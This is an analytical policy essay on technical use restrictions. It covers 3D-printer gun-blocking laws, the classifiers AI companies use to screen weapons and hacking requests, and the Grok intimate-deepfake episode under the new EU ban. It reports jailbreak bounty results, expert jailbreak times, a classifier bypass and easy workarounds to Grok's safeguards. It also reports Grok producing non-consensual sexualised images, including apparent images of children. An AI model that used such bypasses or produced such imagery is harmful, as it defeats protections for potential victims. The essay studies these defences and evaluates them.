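New York will forbid the sale or delivery of any 3D printer without blocking technology. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines printers to include computer-controlled cutting machines. Gun companies that break the rule will face a civil penalty of $5,000 per machine, but licensed gunsmiths can get permission to buy an unrestricted one. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for developers to test their software against. Officials had 90 days to convene a working group, but there seems to be no public report that it has met. Even if everyone keeps to the timetable, the ban won't start until about 2029, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions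 About Feasibility*.

California's bill became weaker in the legislature. The June version required the Department of Justice to publish standards by September 2028, banned sales of printers without blocking starting in December 2029, and made it a crime to disable the blocking to make guns. Amendments in August removed the deadlines and the new crime. The ban now depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules, and the ban follows a year later, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Legislative staff had heard that ASTM would publish only a few months before September 2028, in which case the ban could start as late as 2031. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking for one.

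The amendments also widened the law by removing the June version's exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, medical and other industrial buyers. The final text exempts only printers used exclusively for film and stage props, though the department may add exceptions. Californians can keep the printers they own, as Udinmwen notes in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026), but the final text drops the June version's exemption for private sales of older machines.

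The strictest bill was the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026). It would have required printers to have blocking that "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat, and would have made it a felony for a company to sell a printer without it. After that bill stalled, legislators chose fiat over structure, in Cheng's terms, by passing a different bill, HB 2320, and sending it to the governor. HB 2320 deals with digital gun designs and makes clear that printing guns is a crime, according to Everytown for Gun Safety's *Washington Legislature Passes Critical Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns*.

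Some officials have tried to persuade companies, as the central banks did. In June 2026, 20 prosecutors asked major companies in a letter for meetings and swift action on blocking technology, according to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026).

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A user starts with a file that describes the object's shape. A program called a slicer divides the shape into layers and writes instructions for moving the print head. The printer's built-in software, called firmware, then carries out those instructions.

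The Washington bill described three ways to check for gun parts. The printer's firmware could examine the instructions it receives, but it would have to work out the shape from a long list of movements. A slicer, which turns a design file into those instructions, could examine the original file more easily, but the printer would then have to reject instructions from every other slicer, or users would switch programs. The third design allows several approved slicers, each of which adds a digital signature that the printer verifies, but the signature shows only that the file passed through an approved program.

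The check could look for matches in a database of known gun files, but users can alter a file to avoid a match. The bills therefore called for software that also catches modified versions. One way is to compare an object's geometry, including its dimensions and structural features, with that of known gun parts. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops this technology and would benefit from the mandate, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". But finding similar parts in an engineering catalogue is easier than detecting gun parts, because nobody disguises the parts in a catalogue and an engineer can dismiss a poor match at a glance.

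### Objections and replies

Opponents expect the software to miss many guns. EFF argues that small changes to a design will evade detection, and that a user can print an incomplete or heavily decorated part and finish it by hand. Once skilled designers had worked out these changes, anyone else could download the results, as happened with DeCSS. People can also modify a printer, build one from common components or buy one in another state. Bill Decker, chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", although the association supports the New York and California legislation.

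The software may also block lawful prints. Rory Mir of EFF gives the example of an S-shaped wall hanger, which may resemble an auto sear, a small part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Some harmless pipes also look like gun parts, and a film prop may be designed to look like one. As a hypothetical example, if a state's printers ran a million jobs a month, 100 of them for gun parts, and the software wrongly stopped one lawful job in a thousand, it would block about 1,000 lawful jobs a month to catch at most 100 illegal ones. Loosening the match to catch disguised parts would block more lawful jobs.

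The June version of California's bill required standards for acceptable rates of both kinds of error, but the final law drops that requirement and leaves the details to ASTM and the department. The Senate's public safety staff looked for performance standards for this kind of software and found none.

The burden would fall on different people than it did with banknotes. Printer makers would have to develop or license the software and keep it current, and would probably pass the expense on to their customers. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the California Senate that printers lack the computing power to do the comparison themselves, so every design would have to go to the manufacturer's servers. That would expose private and commercial work to the manufacturer. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* (2026) raises the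 further problem of companies that are legally required to work offline. Unapproved slicer software, including most open-source programs, might stop working with new printers.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, replies that the technology already exists and manufacturers only have to use it. The staff found no performance standards, which doesn't refute Everytown's claim but does mean that nobody has yet shown publicly how well the technology must work or whether it can work that well. The state's police chiefs add that the bill leaves lawful printing alone and prevents guns from being made, whereas existing law punishes people afterwards. Legislators partly conceded the point about evasion in their drafts, since neither Washington's bill nor California's June version required software to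 catch every forbidden file.

Police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. The sponsors' best argument is that a block might discourage a teenager who is younger or less committed. Supporters of age checks make a similar argument about curious children, but it is weaker for printed guns, because a person who prints one has already looked for a design and learned to assemble the parts. If one file fails, the same websites may offer another that works. Blocking would probably stop people who use old, well-known files on a new printer, at least until altered files became as easy to find.

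### A mark and a shape

Central banks control the design of banknotes, so they can put a mark on every note and tell manufacturers what to look for. Nobody has that control over gun designs, and the people who publish them have no reason to mark their files for blocking.

The mark is also hard for a forger to remove, because erasing the rings or disturbing the artwork makes the note look less convincing. A gun part, by contrast, only has to work, so a designer can change much of its shape as long as the surfaces that touch other parts keep their dimensions. Each change makes the shape less like the one in the database.

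The law also treats banknotes and printed guns differently. Almost nobody outside a central bank may make a full-size, two-sided copy of a banknote. But only 11 American states generally prohibit printed guns, and another six require serial numbers, according to Everytown's count. Whether a gun file is legal may therefore depend on the state and on whether the person using it is a licensed manufacturer.

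Most forbidden AI requests resemble gun parts more than banknotes, because they carry no issuer's mark for software to detect. A question about how a piece of malware spreads may come from a security engineer or a thief. Requests are also easier to disguise than gun parts, because a gun part must still fit the rest of the gun, while a user can word a question in many ways or spread it over several conversations. But an AI provider can examine the whole conversation and the model's answer, while a 3D printer receives only a shape.

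A few AI requests do contain a mark. If a user uploads a scan of a banknote and asks for a cleaner copy, the provider could check for the central banks' watermark before running the model. A text-only request for a banknote contains no watermark.

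## Classifiers that screen AI requests for weapons and hacking

Software has to judge a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack by its meaning, because the request carries no watermark. AI companies have probably put more work into screening these requests than into enforcing any other use restriction. Their main tool is a classifier trained to recognise forbidden subjects, which can block an answer even after someone has got past the model's refusal training.

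### From a written list to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a classifier, starting with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals, but allows high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed entries, the classifier would tend to block chemistry in general.

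A classifier learns from examples, and few real users ask how to make nerve agents. The researchers therefore generate most of the examples:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the whole list, both forbidden and allowed, and then answers them.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject in many wordings.
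3. A language model writes disguised versions of forbidden requests, which become further examples.
4. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors and train a language model on everything to score how likely a text is to be forbidden.

The first system had an input classifier for the request and an output classifier for the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer, including the part not yet written, would be harmful. The system cut the answer off the first time this score passed a threshold. A single false alarm could therefore cut off a harmless answer, so as training went on, the training error depended increasingly on the classifier's highest score so far instead of its latest one.

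### The first tests

Anthropic tested a strict prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively took part, spending between 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total.

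None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports. One report appeared to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Partial success may not help a novice much, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell which answers are right. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker tries each one only once. The real protection is weaker because an attacker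 who fails at a step can try again or look elsewhere.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. Automated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions succeeded 86 percent of the time against a model with refusal training alone, but less than 5 percent of the time with the new classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The cost of running the model rose by 23.7 percent.

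The two best-known results therefore come from different systems. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused nearly half of all requests, and the low refusal rate was measured on another system, which those testers never attacked.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the testers' prompts against several versions of the model. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16 percent of the time, and one with refusal training 14 percent. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2 percent, and using both classifiers, to 0.5 percent. The 16 percent figure is probably so low because testers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers. Still, refusal training made little difference against people who were trying hard.

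### Cheaper checks

Checking requests and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt as in the earlier pair, but it cost 50 percent more to run.

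To reduce the computation needed for screening, the researchers added a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

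In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier, the kind of staged checking that a low base rate calls for. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two parts work better together than either does alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens in two stages. OpenAI's first stage checks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

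| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of their attacks got it to answer all eight.

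The fall in cost is clearly large. If the first design cost about what Sharma and colleagues had measured, the final one adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running a model. The gain in security over the first design is less certain, because the last row is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, testers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in that many attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance.

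Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, down from 0.38 percent a year earlier. However, their table also lists an updated version of the earlier two-classifier design at 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from better training and thresholds. At 0.05 percent, the system flags one exchange in 2,000. Most of these flags are presumably mistakes, since so few people ask about making weapons, but most users would rarely see one.

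### How long experts need

Some attackers are more capable than bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues report that specialists outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for a version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared two leading models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

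The protection is also uneven within a single model. Davies said the institute took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A company's strongest checks cover only the subjects it chooses to defend. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models aren't automatically safer. The institute says the differences usually reflect how much effort a company puts into its defences, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

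Seven hours is a great improvement on ten minutes, but it is only one working day for an expert. The time an expert needs may also become a poor measure of difficulty. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a computer can keep trying for much longer than a person.

### Biology, where few people need the forbidden answers

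At first, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for the answers, so the company could refuse nearly everyone who asked with little harm to lawful work.

This became harder in June 2026, when Anthropic released its most capable model in two forms. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra classifiers, while a small group of approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic said at the launch that it was no longer sure the narrow block was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and the model had become good at real laboratory problems, such as predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on this kind of skill, but the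 same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology requests. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Fallbacks for biology, chemistry, hacking and attempts to copy the model's abilities occurred in fewer than 5 percent of all sessions, but that average includes users who never ask about these subjects, and a biologist would have encountered fallbacks constantly.

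Two months later the company worked with outside experts to rewrite the list behind the classifier, then generated new examples and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Patients could now ask about their lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

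Those subjects are hard to separate from weapons work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. A narrow ban is easy to justify while a model offers little beyond textbook knowledge. Once the model can do original research, a much larger share of ordinary biology becomes useful to an attacker.

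### Hacking, where attackers and defenders ask the same thing

Cybersecurity has had this difficulty from the start. A company that wants to know whether its network is safe may hire people to break into it, and they use the same methods as criminals. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic published the categories that its hacking classifiers are meant to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
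|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, code that exploits a flaw | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Partly blocked |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, reading security logs | Meant to pass |

Anthropic says that work in the second row is lawful or harmful depending on who is doing it and "under what authorization". A classifier has no access to either fact, so the company relies on features of the request that tend to accompany lawful or harmful work. It lets anyone use its later models to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in the compiled files that computers run. A program's owner normally has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled file.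 This distinction is a rough guide, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and a careful customer may want to examine a compiled program before installing it.

Another test is whether the model offers a capability that other models don't. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, but not those that only top experts could. That boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the classifier needs retraining even if the rule stays the same.

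The companies have reason to worry about a leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which the unprotected model wrote working attacks on patched flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. With classifiers on, Fable 5.1 is no better at hacking than Opus 4.8, because such requests consistently trigger a fallback.

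Anthropic reports that the classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in its own test set. They blocked far fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more than the classifiers on the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic measured this by having a language model decide which sessions in samples of real traffic were purely defensive, so the result depends on that model's judgment. Refusal training involves the same tradeoff. Anthropic found that its smaller model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor in one set of tests, but also refused harmless requests more often.

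Outside the restricted fields, the classifiers seem to interfere very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The June 2026 bypass

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and for Fable 5 it made the margin larger than ever before. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only harmless material.

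Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

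The company returned Fable 5 to users on 1 July with a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker had claimed another jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was real. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By the first criterion, a jailbreak that revealed a flaw before anyone knew of it would be serious, but the same output would score zero once the flaw was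 widely known.

### Verified access for security professionals

Since the text of a request can't show whether the user has permission, companies have started to check the user. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains who can get them:

- **Defense Access** is open to organisations and to individuals, such as independent researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards.
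- **Red Team Access** is for organisations only.
- **Specialized Access** is also for organisations only, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Approval lets them do work that the classifiers might otherwise interrupt, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works. But Anthropic (2026) told an approved member in September that requests to develop ransomware would stay blocked whatever the member's status.

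Anyone who took over an approved account would get the unlocked model too, which is presumably why members with Defense Access have until 15 December to adopt a login method that resists phishing. Members may use their access only on their own organisation's code and systems. A security firm needs separate approval to examine its customers' systems, and nobody may yet build the unlocked model into a product.

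Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence against attacks, or whose identity it can't confirm. It is more cautious with those that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. People on the free plan can't join, according to Anthropic (2026). Those who don't qualify can still use the public models to review and patch code, check their own source code for flaws and sort through security alerts. For the rest of their work, they must accept the blocks or use a weaker model.

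OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, follows a similar principle: "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company began widening the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members with the highest access could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less. Botcrawl reported that this version allowed tasks such as examining compiled programs without their source code, which is close to what Anthropic withholds from the public.

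OpenAI limits members of the programme to defensive work on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. It has no obvious way to confirm that permission for each request, so it relies largely on the contract to enforce the rule. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply to the programme, which gives members a strong reason to comply. OpenAI also bars approved government users from offensive operations.

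Biologists waited longer for similar access. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models, while it enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme developed with the US government. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also offered to consider exemptions for rare-disease projects affected by the classifiers.

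### Researchers who were blocked

There seems to be no public figure for how often the classifiers block qualified professionals, so most of the evidence comes from individual accounts. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, describes asking Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code about a worm that attacks Claude Code. The tool blocked the question and pointed the writer to the verification programme. A defender would need this information, but an attacker could also use it to improve the worm.

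The security researcher Helton reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he got the same kind of notice, applied to the programme and was approved a few days later. He mainly criticised the controls for being too weak, calling them "more of a suggestion" not to write ransomware.

Anthropic's descriptions aren't entirely consistent. In the list it published in July, Anthropic counts taking malware apart to study it as benign, but on the programme's October page it warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. The classifiers can wrongly block even approved members. Anthropic gives members a form for reporting these blocks and says its staff will review each case.

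Anthropic's reply to critics of Fable 5's classifiers is that it expected the frustration and accepted it so that everyone else could have the model sooner. Some independent writers broadly agree. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the filters "quite sensitive" but says Anthropic was within its rights. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi was annoyed that he couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own safety report, but he argued that the realistic alternative to a Fable with blocks was having only Opus, so a user who falls back to Opus in 5 percent of cases is still better off.

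That argument works for people who rarely trigger the classifiers, but it is much weaker for a virologist, who got answers from Opus nearly every time. It also depends on the assumption that Anthropic could not have released the model with narrower blocks, which outsiders can't check.

### Law and company policy

Hacking and making biological weapons are crimes, but AI companies largely decide what a model will discuss, what thresholds to use and what conditions to set for verified access. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, which sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks. Anthropic's rule that a model may search source code but not compiled files comes from neither the law nor the code of practice. A person who gets past a classifier without committing any other crime has mainly broken a contract, since the US Copyright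 Office doubts that section 1201 covers jailbreaks.

The export controls of June 2026 were an exception because they were legally binding. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The ban was also far blunter than the classifiers. Newswav's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* reports that security leaders from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and elsewhere called it "dangerous" in an open letter because it took a useful tool away from defenders.

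### Who pays

Computing is no longer the provider's main expense. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. It also pays testers, reviews applications and is setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new jailbreaks.

Screening also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days by default, even for business customers, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Some customers are exempt, and the company is developing a system that would monitor data stored under the customer's control.

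Security researchers face paperwork and delays, and the burden is heavier for those who work alone. A company can apply once for all its staff and seek any of the three levels of access, while an independent researcher with the same skills needs a paid plan and can get only the lowest level.

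## Grok and the EU ban on intimate deepfakes

AI companies mostly wrote their own rules on weapons and hacking, but EU law covers intimate deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of a real person made without that person's consent. Since 2 December 2026, it has required providers of image generators to have technical safeguards against them. Legislators adopted the requirement after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X over the previous winter.

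### What Grok produced

Grok is available through its own app and website, and as an account on X that users can address in public. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit any photograph on the network, whether or not the person in it agreed. Users began asking it to put women into bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results in public, often just below the original picture. Some users did the same with pictures of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that the edited images showed children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

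Three organisations estimated the scale:

| Who counted | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European research group | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| *The New York Times* | Nine days around New Year | 4.4 million images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
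| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days from 29 December | Random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children |

The campaign group's estimate is the highest partly because the group counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as well as people in sexual poses, and men as well as women. It also didn't examine the users' requests, so it couldn't distinguish edits of real people's photographs from pictures of invented people, or tell whether a picture was already revealing before Grok changed it.

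Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the evidence doesn't support "at least". The figure is extrapolated from roughly 100 pictures in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000. Some of those pictures may also fall outside the legal definition of abuse material, because the group counted pictures of children in swimsuits. Even so, 18,000 images in 11 days would be appalling.

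These numbers also weaken one excuse for poor safeguards. Checks produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare, but this misuse wasn't rare. If 0.5 percent of Grok's pictures showed sexualised children, they were 500 times as common as forbidden requests in the earlier illustration, where the rate was 1 in 100,000. If a check had caught 95 percent of such pictures and wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of the others, about five in six of the pictures it blocked would have shown sexualised children.

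### What xAI and X changed

In the first days of January, X relied on the threat of punishment, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Software restrictions came later, in three steps.

On 9 January, people who asked Grok for pictures in public replies began receiving a message that only paying subscribers could have them. A subscription gives the company a payment record, which may discourage some users and makes others easier to trace, but it does not limit what the pictures can show. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

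On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user, including subscribers. This was the first measure that depended on what the edited image would show.

The same announcement introduced a geoblock to stop users on X from generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. This restriction depended on the user's apparent location, while the ban on edits applied everywhere.

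A geoblock is easy to evade with a VPN, and it also suits this harm badly because it depends on the user's location, while the person in the picture may live somewhere else. If a man in Texas makes an image of a woman in Manchester, a British geoblock doesn't stop him, and her colleagues may still see the image. The company also has to decide what is illegal in each country, which often depends on details. For example, British law on sharing intimate images covers people shown only in their underwear, while the new EU ban generally doesn't.

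British law encourages this approach to some extent. When Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation of X, it pointed out that the Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. Indonesia and Malaysia instead blocked Grok altogether for part of January, which also stopped people there from using it for homework or translation.

### What testers found

Journalists tested each restriction within hours or days, and most of the gaps they found took no skill to exploit. After the company first put one way of editing pictures behind a paywall, The Verge reported that free users could still edit them with X's own editing button and with the separate Grok app and website.

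The second step had the same weakness. WIRED reported on 15 January that Grok's website still produced revealing edits of real people. Its reporters used free accounts in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from photographs of two men. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, told the magazine that he could still generate photorealistic nudity on the website that the Grok account on X would not produce. The Verge also got revealing edits from a free account in Britain, one of the countries where the geoblock should have mattered most. A Verge reporter later found that Grok would still undress photographs of him, so the safeguards may have worked better for pictures of women than of men.

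Reuters ran the most systematic check. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised versions. In many of the requests they stated that the person had not consented or would feel humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January, just as the new restrictions came in, and with 29 of 43 (67 percent) at the end of the month. The samples are small and the reporters didn't choose their requests at random, so the fall may mean little. But the tests show that Grok was still far from reliably refusing such requests two weeks after the announcement, and that it often complied even when told that the person had not consented.

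Reuters also sent the same or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. Safeguards that stopped these requests therefore existed in January 2026, which matters because the new law measures a provider against the state of the art.

By then the flood of public images from the Grok account had largely ended. A restriction on the account stops casual users and keeps the pictures from appearing below a woman's posts, where her followers would see them. Someone willing to open another app can still make the image and upload it.

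### What the EU prohibits

The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which legislators adopted on 8 July 2026 mainly to simplify and delay other parts of the AI Act. It adds two practices to those that Article 5 of the Act prohibits.

Point (ba) concerns adults as well as children. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must be for that particular picture or recording.

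Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive on child abuse, and applies regardless of consent. The only exception is for people who have a "without right" defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime. The exception can also protect people who test whether a system complies with the ban, since they might otherwise commit a serious offence by producing such an image.

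Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the articles, narrows point (ba). It defines intimate parts as the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover a realistic picture of a partly undressed person if none of these is visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening.

This ban would therefore probably not cover most of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious, even if the women in them felt humiliated. The campaign group's estimate of 3 million images includes many such pictures. Grok's own rule against revealing clothing is broader than the EU ban, at least on paper. Other laws may still apply to bikini edits, including national rules on privacy and on a person's right to their own image, which the new regulation leaves in place.

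### Providers, deployers and private users

A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two situations. The first is when the system is intended for making the forbidden material. This covers an app advertised as a way to undress photographs of classmates, and adding a filter does not exempt it from the ban.

The other concerns systems such as Grok, which people use for many other things. Such a system is prohibited if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the provider also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A model that could draw a naked person is therefore lawful if its provider reliably stops people from making it draw a real one. The recital expressly allows companies to develop the underlying capability.

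The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider from liability for a single fluke. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold, and a user who keeps trying can be likely to succeed even when each request is likely to fail. If each attempt works 1 percent of the time, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A regulator who tested only whether requests usually failed would miss this risk.

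A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material, including by getting around a provider's safeguards. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator to make pictures of furniture doesn't break it, even if the generator produces a nude by accident.

Private individuals are mostly outside this part of the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a nude deepfake of a classmate for his own use risks liability under criminal law instead. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to publish such deepfakes when they are likely to cause serious harm, but governments have until June 2027 to put it into national law. The AI Act's restriction therefore applies mainly to providers, which is unusual for a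 use restriction and makes their software more important.

### When safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use. They correspond closely to the places where a check can sit:

- **Before release:** cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- **While the model runs:** safe prompt design, guardrails on requests, classification and filtering, and controls on the output
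- **Around the model:** usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and a procedure for reporting material so that the provider can act on it

The measures listed are examples, and a provider can combine them or choose others. Because the regulation doesn't require any single technique, legislators don't have to pass a new law when attackers defeat one.

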